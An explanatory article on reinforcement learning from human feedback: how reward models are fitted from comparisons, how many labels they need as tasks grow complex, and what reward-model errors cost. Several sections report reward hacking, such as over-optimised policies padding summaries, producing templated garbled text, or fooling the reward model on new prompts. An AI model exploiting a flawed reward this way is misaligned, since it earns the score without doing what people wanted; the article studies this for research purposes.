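# How much human feedback reward learning needs as tasks grow more complex, and what errors in the reward cost

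## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reward learning trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's output, a separate model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the system towards output that this model scores highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers used to train the first popular chat assistants. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different behaviours, and those that earn higher scores become more probable.

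The modern form of this method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). One task was to make a simulated robot do a backflip. It is unclear what formula would reward a good backflip, but people recognise one on sight, so a person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach the robot. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the same idea to train language models to summarise Reddit posts.

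Both teams collected comparisons rather than asking people to write ideal answers or give marks out of ten. The usual reason, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, is that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Christiano and colleagues also found comparisons easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

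### From judgments to a trained policy

A policy is the AI system's rule for choosing responses. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Training starts from a reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

The researchers first sampled summaries of each Reddit post from the current policy, the reference policy and several other sources, including the summary the post's writer had supplied. Hired labellers then read two summaries of the same post and picked the better one. Each such judgment is a label, and the released dataset contains 64,832 of them. Labels are noisy even under careful management. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

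Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes in a post and a summary and returns a single number. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the difference. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, then d is 1 and people should pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0 gives an even split. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap in Elo points predicting how often the stronger player wins. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

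The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level. The formula also assumes, not quite correctly, that all labellers share one hidden reward and that their error rate falls towards zero as the gap between two responses widens. Christiano and colleagues included a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy comparisons. Labellers also differ in expertise and values, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that ignoring those differences can bias the fitted reward.

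The same survey works through the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the response and d now denotes the number of features. Fitting the reward model is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. For a language model, the features come from the network's internal representation of the text. There are 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

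The last step is to optimise the policy. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly, but the usual objective has a second term:

average reward-model score − β × (distance from the reference policy)

The constant β sets how heavily the distance is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of summaries that people labelled, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's output moves away from those summaries. Researchers can then sample from the new policy, collect new labels and repeat the process.

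### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The distance in the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each response drawn from the optimised policy has a probability under that policy and a probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, measured in nats. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. Removing the worse half of the reference policy's responses and doubling the probability of the rest gives a policy log 2, or about 0.69 nats, away. Keeping only the best thousandth gives a policy about 6.9 nats away.

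There is a simpler way to optimise against a reward model than reinforcement learning, and it leaves the network's weights alone. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This is roughly like keeping the top 1/n of the reference policy's responses, which would put the policy log n nats away, and the standard formula takes off a small correction:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

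With n = 1,000, this gives 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, so best-of-n is only suitable for small amounts of optimisation, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound, and the gap can be large. In their counterexample, there are only two possible responses, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can then move the policy by at most 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n does. For long texts, the formula is usually close to the true value because the same text almost never appears twice among the n draws.

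A limit set in advance on KL divergence during training does not carry over from one optimization method to another. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce a comparable improvement or a comparable amount of damage.

### Why the reward model is only a proxy

The true reward is the score that would fully express what the people giving feedback want. Nobody has access to it, so training uses the reward model's estimate, called a proxy reward. Some experimenters, including Gao and colleagues, replace the people with a large "gold" reward model so that they can compute the true reward directly.

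The two differ for several reasons. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert separates approximation error, where the network cannot represent what people want, from estimation error, where it picks up accidents of the particular labels it saw. More labels reduce estimation error but do little for approximation error. They also don't help if labellers consistently reward the wrong thing, since the reward model will then reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

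A learned reward also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single score, as Lambert complains. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) centre their account on this compression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and argue that removing the human labellers does not remove the problem. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and an automatic checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up working.

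Suppose, then, that labellers tend to choose longer summaries because the longer ones usually cover more of the post. In the labelled data length and coverage rise together, and a reward model can fit the labels fairly well by giving credit for either. It ends up giving some credit for merely sounding thorough. Here are some invented numbers for what happens next, on the assumption that the best achievable true reward is 3:

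| Policy | Reward-model score | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Light optimisation: summaries cover more of the post | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heavy optimisation: summaries fill up with confident padding | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The last column shows regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable. Overoptimisation occurs between the light and the heavy policy, where the reward model's score keeps rising after the true reward has stopped. This differs from overfitting, in which the reward model does badly on new labels of the same kind as its training labels. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains it, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is the wrong target.

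The padding is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high proxy reward without achieving what the reward was meant to capture. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly uses the term for an agent that performs well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward. Formal definitions differ on what counts as "poorly". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do the light and heavy policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts something as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy training began with. The heavy policy meets this definition too, since its true reward is −1 and the starting policy's is 0. If the heavy policy's true reward were 0.5, the proxy would still be hackable by the first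 definition, but no reward hacking would have occurred by the second, because people would still be slightly better off than before training.

The numbers in the preceding example are invented, but the bias towards length is real. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer responses are over-represented among those people choose in preference datasets. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the study's larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

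*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It used a language model to rewrite responses to be wordier, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. People and models that score responses then judged the pairs. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed in over 50%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because people judged only 100 pairs per feature, with three judgments for each pair. Still, on average these features were associated with slightly lower human preference and clearly higher reward-model preference, which is hard to attribute to noise.

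Heavy optimisation can also produce failures that are hard to predict from the labels. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimised a policy, which then summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and went on to include several question marks and some swearing. The policy's other summaries followed much the same template, including those of posts about a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend.

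### How many labels, and what the remaining error costs

We need to know how many labels it takes to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, and how much true reward is lost to the errors that always remain. Statisticians call the first quantity a sample complexity, the number of labels needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The accuracy to ask for depends on how much true reward is lost to the remaining errors, and that loss depends on where the errors occur as well as how large they are.

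Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot cleaning a house that has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy reward that leaves out the kitchen is safe in their sense, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the owner. If it also leaves out the bedroom, it is no longer safe, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

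The number of labels affects how they can be collected and checked, as well as what they cost. The people responsible can read a few hundred labels themselves, argue over the hard cases and perhaps consult the public about them. If they need a million, they have to delegate, which requires instructions, interfaces, quality checks and some defence against labellers who put in errors on purpose. The summarisation project already had to delegate. Its training labels took thousands of hours of labellers' time, so a million at the same pace would take tens of thousands. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout, because labellers in an earlier project had been rewarding something other than what the researchers meant by quality. Buying labels from a vendor also involves waste. Lambert describes a typical contract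 of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws out much of the first batches.

It seems obvious that more complex tasks need more labels. Whether they do depends on what "complex" means, and the literature uses at least four meanings:

- The size of the reward class, which is the set of reward functions the learner considers possible. With a weighted sum of features, this comes down to the number of weights.
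- The number of possible responses or outcomes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^225 different texts of 48 tokens, the length limit for the Reddit summaries. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go further and let an outcome be everything that a coding agent will observe while it runs a company's software.
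- The number of separate qualities that matter. Labellers in the summarisation project rated coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality, and a general assistant has many more to get right.
- The difficulty or length of the task, for the system that does it or for the person who judges it. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. Nobody can compare two large software projects that fast.

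A task can be complex in one of these ways and simple in another. A backflip is hard to perform, but a viewer can judge it in seconds. A short poem is easy for a language model to produce, but people may disagree about its merits on a dozen criteria. The number of labels needed can also grow with one kind of complexity and not another. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, the learner has to find ten weights, whether the policy can write a thousand different responses or 10^225. If the reward could be any function, each possible response adds another unknown.

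## How reward-model accuracy grows with the number of labels

The most direct way to measure how the number of labels affects accuracy is to train reward models on progressively larger sets of labels, then check how often each model's predictions match people's choices on new comparisons. This takes little compute because it doesn't require optimising a policy. In this section, a complex task mostly means one that is hard to do or hard to judge, because the published experiments differ in those respects.

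### Early label counts

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels on each of eight standard simulated-robot tasks, and nearly matched reinforcement learning trained on the true reward. For seven Atari games they used 5,500 labels per game, and the results varied widely. In the driving game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of a second or two from that game are confusing to watch.

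| Task | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, standard tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Simulated robot, backflips | 900 | Flips and lands upright consistently |
| Enduro, staying level with other cars | about 1,300 | Works for much of each episode |
| Atari games, scoring points | 5,500 each | From better than the true reward to stuck on level one |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | People prefer them to the post writers' own summaries |

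The label counts in this table are what each team chose to collect, and the smallest number that would have worked could be much lower, so the table doesn't show how the number of labels needed grows with complexity. The robots' reward models were also trained from scratch, while the summarisation reward model started from a pretrained language model. Labels differ in how much information they carry, too. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. A task that is hard to specify doesn't necessarily need many more labels, since the backflip took only 200 more than the standard robot tasks. With text, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, so 700 labels would have achieved almost nothing.

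On the single task of summarization, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the labels added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on held-out comparisons, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. The three doublings from 8,000 labels to 64,000 therefore added a little over three points. At the same rate, another five points would take about 1.5 million labels in total.

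That rate is specific to one dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) repeated the measurement on four public preference datasets and found that the gain per doubling depended heavily on the dataset. It was highest for SafeRLHF, a collection about harmful requests, at 2.4% to 4.7%. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling. These gains were measured on held-out comparisons. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, adding labels often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The paper also mentions that Meta's Llama 2 team still saw accuracy improve at 2.9 million examples, so there is no agreed point at which labels stop helping.

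### WorldPM and fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used more than 200 times as many comparisons as the summarisation project. Buying that many labels would have been too expensive, so they used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they picked two answers with different net votes and treated the higher one as preferred. These aren't quite labels, since voters never had to compare the two answers directly. They trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million such pairs and tested them during training on 12 sets of comparisons from other sources. They measured test loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the response that ought to win.

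The results depended on what the test asked for:

- **Adversarial tests** pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a planted error, drifts off topic or leaves something out. Loss fell as a power law for every size of model, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion.
- **Objective tests** pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, in subjects such as maths, coding and science. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion model improved weakly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5-billion model improved on none.
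- **Subjective tests** ask which response somebody liked better. The judges were users of Chatbot Arena (a website, now called Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' responses), trained annotators, and GPT-4. Here loss soon levelled off or even rose, whatever the size of the model.

The adversarial result makes sense given the order in which the models learned. Longer answers usually get more votes, and very early in training the models were already 82% accurate on pairs where the longer answer had won. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, they started at 57% and improved slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Adversarial tests contain many pairs on which an easy shortcut fails, so they probably show this slow improvement better than other tests do. Objective tests also require the model to recognise the right answer, and forum votes won't teach a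 small model much science, even though they can teach it that people prefer correct answers to science questions.

The subjective result is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a difference in taste: with more data, their models gave less weight to length and formatting, while Arena users and GPT-4 continued to favor both. To test this, they added separate terms for length and formatting to the evaluation, so that the reward model was no longer penalized for ignoring them. The largest model then outperformed the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's judgments. But more training data still didn't help, for reasons Wang and colleagues leave open, so taste in formatting can explain only part of the result.

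Some of the human votes are also wrong. One Arena question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred an invalid proof that it must. WorldPM gave the higher score to a response with a counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). This is a hand-picked case, so we can't infer from it how common such votes are.

Adding conventional preference data barely improves accuracy at predicting Arena votes either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on three existing datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Accuracy at predicting Arena votes was 64.8%, 65.1% and 68.1%, a gain of about three points for roughly a hundred times as much data. Accuracy at picking the correct maths answer rose from 69.9% to 72.8% and then 79.4%. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than size.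 Training on the forum votes first raised the 7,000-pair model's maths accuracy to 77.2%, close to the 79.4% reached with 800,000 pairs and no forum votes.

### Varied prompts and effective sample size

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), reward models were better at picking out correct solutions to maths questions when the same number of labels covered more questions, with fewer solutions to each. One series of training sets used all 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other fixed 40 solutions per question and increased the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. Both series covered the same totals, starting at 55,000 labels. The advantage of training on more questions was larger when the reward model had to choose among 64 candidates than among 4. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may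 not carry over exactly to human preferences.

The reason is that labels on the same prompt partly repeat one another. After a few dozen comparisons between summaries of a post about a broken fridge, further comparisons mostly confirm which details of that fridge matter. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

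effective number of labels = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between labels on the same prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (pure repetition). Suppose a team collects 10,000 labels by comparing 500 pairs of responses to each of 20 prompts, and ρ is only 0.05. The denominator is about 26, so the 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 385 independent ones. A thousand labels on a thousand unrelated prompts would be equivalent to a thousand independent labels. Labelling more responses to the same 20 prompts would add little, because the effective number can't exceed 20/0.05, or 400.

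The value of ρ is invented, and the formula strictly applies to estimating an average, so it is only a guide to what a neural network will learn. It is still useful for checking reported comparison counts. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses up to 300,000 comparisons, but they cover only 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons each. At the same ρ, they would be equivalent to about 19,000 independent comparisons.

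Different prompts can also overlap if they ask for much the same thing, though it is less clear how much this matters. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole network. Adding rarer programming topics made little difference. But Shen, Sharma and Qin found that a model trained on 10,000 labels from SafeRLHF did better than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Relevance to the test seems to have mattered more there than variety or size.

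Noise also reduces the effective number of labels. If labellers flip a share p of their judgments at random, a response that people really prefer with probability P will win with probability p + (1 − 2p)P. With 30% of labels flipped, an 80% preference looks like a 62% preference. The right response still wins more often, so the reward model can still learn the right order. But the margin over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 12, and the number of labels needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse of its square, so the team needs at least six times as many labels.

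Shen, Sharma and Qin deliberately flipped labels and concluded that reward models lose little performance until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, 13 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset kept over 90% of their best accuracy. That measure understates the loss because guessing gives 50%. A model that drops from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The models' predictions also became less confident, with probabilities bunching around 50%.

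Real errors are rarely random, and removing them can improve accuracy more than adding data. Wang and colleagues took pairs from Quora, another question-and-answer site, and removed those where an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4% with fewer pairs. The same filter barely changed accuracy with pairs from StackExchange, which has stricter moderation. Despite the gain on Quora, they didn't use the filter for WorldPM, because a filtered dataset trains the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences.

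### More prompts for the policy

Policy training also uses prompts, but the reward model scores the responses, so people don't need to label them. The evidence so far suggests that extra prompts don't make up for a shortage of labels.

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for policy training. The scores given by the reward model rose throughout training, while results on most maths and programming tests improved early and then flattened out. Sampling four responses per prompt instead of one helped, but going from four to sixteen added much less. Bigger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are limiting the policy's improvement.

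*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a larger scale. The team, at ByteDance, added five million prompts to an original one million, and the overall test score stayed at 37.7. Their reward model rated the policy's response above the reference answer on about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read these responses and found that many were reward hacking and were worse than the reference.

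So they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, where the policy had not yet found a way to fool the reward model. They also put coding and maths prompts first, because automatic checks and known answers make those harder to cheat on. Together, the two changes raised the score to 38.8. With a larger model, human graders' scores rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. These gains are modest, but they suggest that choosing prompts carefully can delay the damage from a flawed reward model, while simply adding more prompts gives the policy more chances to exploit it.

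### Public preference data in 2026

These results are hard to compare with practice at the leading companies. According to Lambert's book on RLHF, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for training models are Nvidia's HelpSteer series, and HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues used, supplied only about 7,000 comparisons. Much larger collections exist, but the one used to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, for example, relies heavily on AI labelling, and its makers released the models without the data. The balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is also unknown.

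Most of the other public human judgments come from voting websites:

- Arena has made two general releases, which *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) pools. They cover June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. The second holds 135,634 votes on 53 models, by the count in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), and the first about 100,000.
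- The French government's arena has released more than 250,000 votes and 600,000 prompts under open licences, as *compar:IA* (2026) reports.
- The HUMAINE leaderboard has 174,000 votes, along with the voters' age, country, ethnicity and politics. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses it to study how groups disagree.

About 660,000 votes are plenty for ranking chatbots, but far fewer are available for more specific questions. For example, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* narrowed HUMAINE to 15 models and had 2,998 votes from Republicans, or about 29 for each pair of models.

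Data on long tasks is even scarcer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, which it describes as the largest open collection of its kind. Voters spent between one and ten minutes trying out the websites for each comparison, so the labels took voters at least 114 hours in total. Christiano and colleagues got 5,500 labels on an Atari game in about five hours. Each label can therefore take longer on a complex task, even if the task doesn't need more labels.

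### What held-out accuracy averages over

Held-out accuracy is an average over comparisons that researchers set aside, usually from the same source as the training labels. Suppose that in one comparison in 200, the labeler's choice depends on confident padding, and that the reward model gets all of these comparisons wrong. Correcting these errors would raise its accuracy by half a percentage point, less than Stiennon and colleagues gained from doubling their labels. The change would be hard to see on a chart of accuracy against number of labels. But if padding earns a high score, a policy trained against this reward model can learn to put it in every response.

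A scoring rule's measured accuracy can vary with whose responses it judges, a problem known as distribution shift. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, but about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from models trained with human feedback. Their reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on the latter summaries.

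## Labels needed as the set of possible rewards grows

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot cares about some rooms and not others, and the robot has to learn which ones from the owner's choices between cleaning plans. Each choice is a label. With three rooms there are 8 possible rewards, and with k rooms there are 2^k. This set of possible rewards is the reward class, and a more complex task here means one with a larger class. Twenty rooms give about a million possible rewards, but the robot needs far fewer labels than that because each label can rule out many rewards at once.

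To see how many it needs, assume that the owner never makes a mistake. Take a candidate reward that would mispredict at least a share ε of the owner's choices. The chance that it happens to predict n choices correctly in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). If the class has |R| members, the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most |R| times as large. To keep that chance below δ, this many labels are enough:

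n = (ln |R| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, 20 rooms take about 1,700 labels and 40 rooms take about 3,100. Going from 20 to 40 rooms multiplies the number of possible rewards by about a million but less than doubles the number of labels. If the owner's choices are noisy, the denominator is usually closer to ε², but the logarithm stays. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) proves a bound for noisy comparisons that contains the same ln |R|.

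The logarithm keeps the number of labels small only if the class of rewards has some structure. If the owner might want any set of plans, rather than any set of rooms, then N possible plans give 2^N rewards and the robot needs labels in proportion to N. In summarization, N is astronomically large even if the summaries are short. A learner can succeed with a realistic number of labels only because it rules out almost all conceivable rewards from the start.

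### Rewards with d weights

Most rewards vary continuously, so the class of possible rewards is infinite. The usual solution is to count only rewards that differ noticeably. The covering number is the size of the smallest set of rewards such that every reward in the class is within ε of a member of that set, on every response. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on the number of labels that both grow with the logarithm of the covering number. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and each weight has about 1/ε distinguishable values, the covering number is about (1/ε)^d. Its logarithm is d × ln(1/ε), so d takes the place of the number of rooms in the earlier example.

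Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this linear case directly. They fit the weights to n comparisons in the standard way and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

The error here is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward difference between two responses, over the labelled pairs. C is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. The n labels have to determine d weights, and each weight contributes a squared error proportional to 1/n, so the total squared error is proportional to d/n and the error itself to √(d/n). Doubling d therefore doubles the number of labels needed for a given error, and halving the error takes four times as many labels.

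If most comparisons are close calls, standard theory for logistic regression puts the error at about 2√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With 10 features, for example, getting the error down to 0.1 takes about 4,000 labels. An error of that size turns a true 50% preference into a predicted preference of only 52.5%.

| Number of features | Labels for an error of 0.1 | Labels for an error of 0.05 |
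|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
| 4,096 (as in LLaMA 7B) | 1.6 million | 6.6 million |
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 4.9 million | 19.7 million |

Zhu and colleagues show that any method of turning n labels into a policy has regret of at least a constant times √(d/n) on some problems, so a better statistical method can't improve the rate in general. They also give a method that achieves this rate if the labels have good coverage of the responses an ideal policy would give.

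The one exception comes from Zhao and colleagues, who measure regret on the objective with the KL penalty. A policy trained on that objective shifts probability gradually as estimated rewards change, rather than jumping to whichever response has the highest estimate. A small error in the reward model therefore changes the policy only a little, and near the optimum a small change reduces the objective very little. Regret is then proportional to the squared error divided by β, or roughly d/(βn), so halving it takes only twice as many labels.

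However, the best penalised policy isn't the best policy overall. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound the difference by a term proportional to β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy. Lowering β reduces that term but requires more labels to reach the same penalised loss.

### Whether d means anything for a neural network

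Zhu and colleagues get a definite value of d by holding the pretrained network fixed and fitting only its last layer. They note that this is a simplification, and Liu and colleagues say the usual practice is to train the whole reward model. Counting every parameter as a feature is impractical, because the formula above would then require 5.2 trillion labels for a model with 13 billion parameters to reach an error of 0.1.

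Counting only the features in the last layer is not a good way to estimate how many labels a model needs either. By that count, bigger models should need more labels, because they generally have wider last layers. But in the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, bigger reward models were more accurate when trained on the same labels.

A more sensible count would include only the directions in which the features vary enough to matter. Statisticians have a formula for this, called the effective dimension:

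effective d = sum over all directions of v / (v + λ)

Here v is the variance of the feature differences along a direction, and λ reflects how strongly the fit penalises large weights. A direction with v far above λ adds almost 1 to the effective dimension, and one with v far below λ adds almost nothing. Suppose a network has 4,096 features, whose differences have a variance of 1 along 20 directions and 0.0001 along the rest, and λ is 0.01. The effective dimension is then about 60, and reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 24,000 labels, compared with 1.6 million if all 4,096 dimensions counted in full.

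These numbers are invented, but something like this probably explains why reward learning works at all with tens of thousands of labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. Pretraining would then reduce the number of labels needed by making the qualities people care about prominent among the features. The calculation holds only if the true reward barely depends on the weak directions, which is hard to test with labels in which those directions barely vary.

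Some evidence also suggests that d is not fixed at any size. If it were, each doubling of the labels should add less accuracy than the one before, but in the summarisation project the gain per doubling stayed roughly constant. One possible explanation is that extra labels make weaker features learnable, so the effective dimension grows with the dataset. In that case, d is a poor basis for a labelling budget. A task with more independent qualities to judge will probably still need more labels, other things being equal.

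### Tasks with many steps

When a system acts over many steps, the most cautious assumption is that every action in every situation has its own unrelated reward. Let S be the number of situations (states), A the number of actions and H the number of steps. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, let people compare two runs of the task, or the remainders of two runs. They scale rewards so that the best policy's total is at most 1, and ask how many comparisons it takes to find a policy within ε of the best:

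at least about S × A / ε², at most about H² × S × A × log(S/δ) / ε²

The method works backwards from the last step. In each state, it holds a tournament between the actions. It follows each action with the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and people compare the resulting runs. Mistakes can add up over H steps, so each tournament has to be accurate to about ε/H. Telling two actions apart at that accuracy takes about (H/ε)² comparisons, and there are S × A state-action pairs.

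On a four-by-four grid where the robot moves right or down, S is 16, A is 2 and H is 6. With ε at 0.1, the bounds are about 3,200 and 115,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and the logarithm. Xu and colleagues needed far fewer simulated comparisons on a grid of this size. Their method nearly always found the best route with almost noiseless comparisons and at most eight runs per state. But the bounds are for the hardest problems and noisier comparisons, and this grid had rewards on only three squares.

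Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons mostly doesn't need a theory of its own. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the people giving feedback. The interface keeps a list of the rewards still consistent with the comparisons so far. Before giving the algorithm the reward for a run, it checks whether the rewards on the list all assign the run roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the run with a fixed reference run several times. The interface then converts the run's share of wins into a reward and removes the rewards inconsistent with that result from the list.

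The algorithm needs no more practice runs than it would with a known reward. The number of human judgments depends on how hard the reward is to learn and how accurate the learned reward must be. An agent could therefore practise a difficult manoeuvre millions of times while people judge only a small fraction of the attempts. This fits the low label count for the backflip.

For the tabular case, the count is

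H² × S² × A² / (α² × ε²)

up to logarithms, where α is the lowest slope of the curve that relates reward differences to choice probabilities. This is worse than the bound of Xu and colleagues by a factor of S × A, or 32 on the small grid, even before counting α. In exchange, the interface works with many existing algorithms and isn't limited to problems small enough to write out as a table. Wang and colleagues also modify one algorithm from the inside and get a bound that grows in proportion to the complexity of the reward class, where the interface's bound for the same algorithm grows with its cube.

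### When one response is far better

The slope α gets very small when rewards have a wide range. Zhao and colleagues' bound for comparisons has a similar problem. If rewards lie between 0 and B, it contains a factor of e^B, while the corresponding bound for absolute ratings contains only B². These factors are about 20 and 9 at B = 3, but about 22,000 and 100 at B = 10.

When a very good response is compared with a very bad one, the good one almost always wins, so the label adds little information. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the better response wins. The full formula, given by Liu and colleagues, also multiplies by the squared difference in the responses' features, so very different responses are worth comparing as long as the outcome isn't nearly certain.

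| Reward difference | How often the better response wins | Labels that carry as much information as one close call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 |

When two responses differ in reward by 10, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learner can distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 11 only by how often the worse response wins, so it has to observe many of these rare wins.

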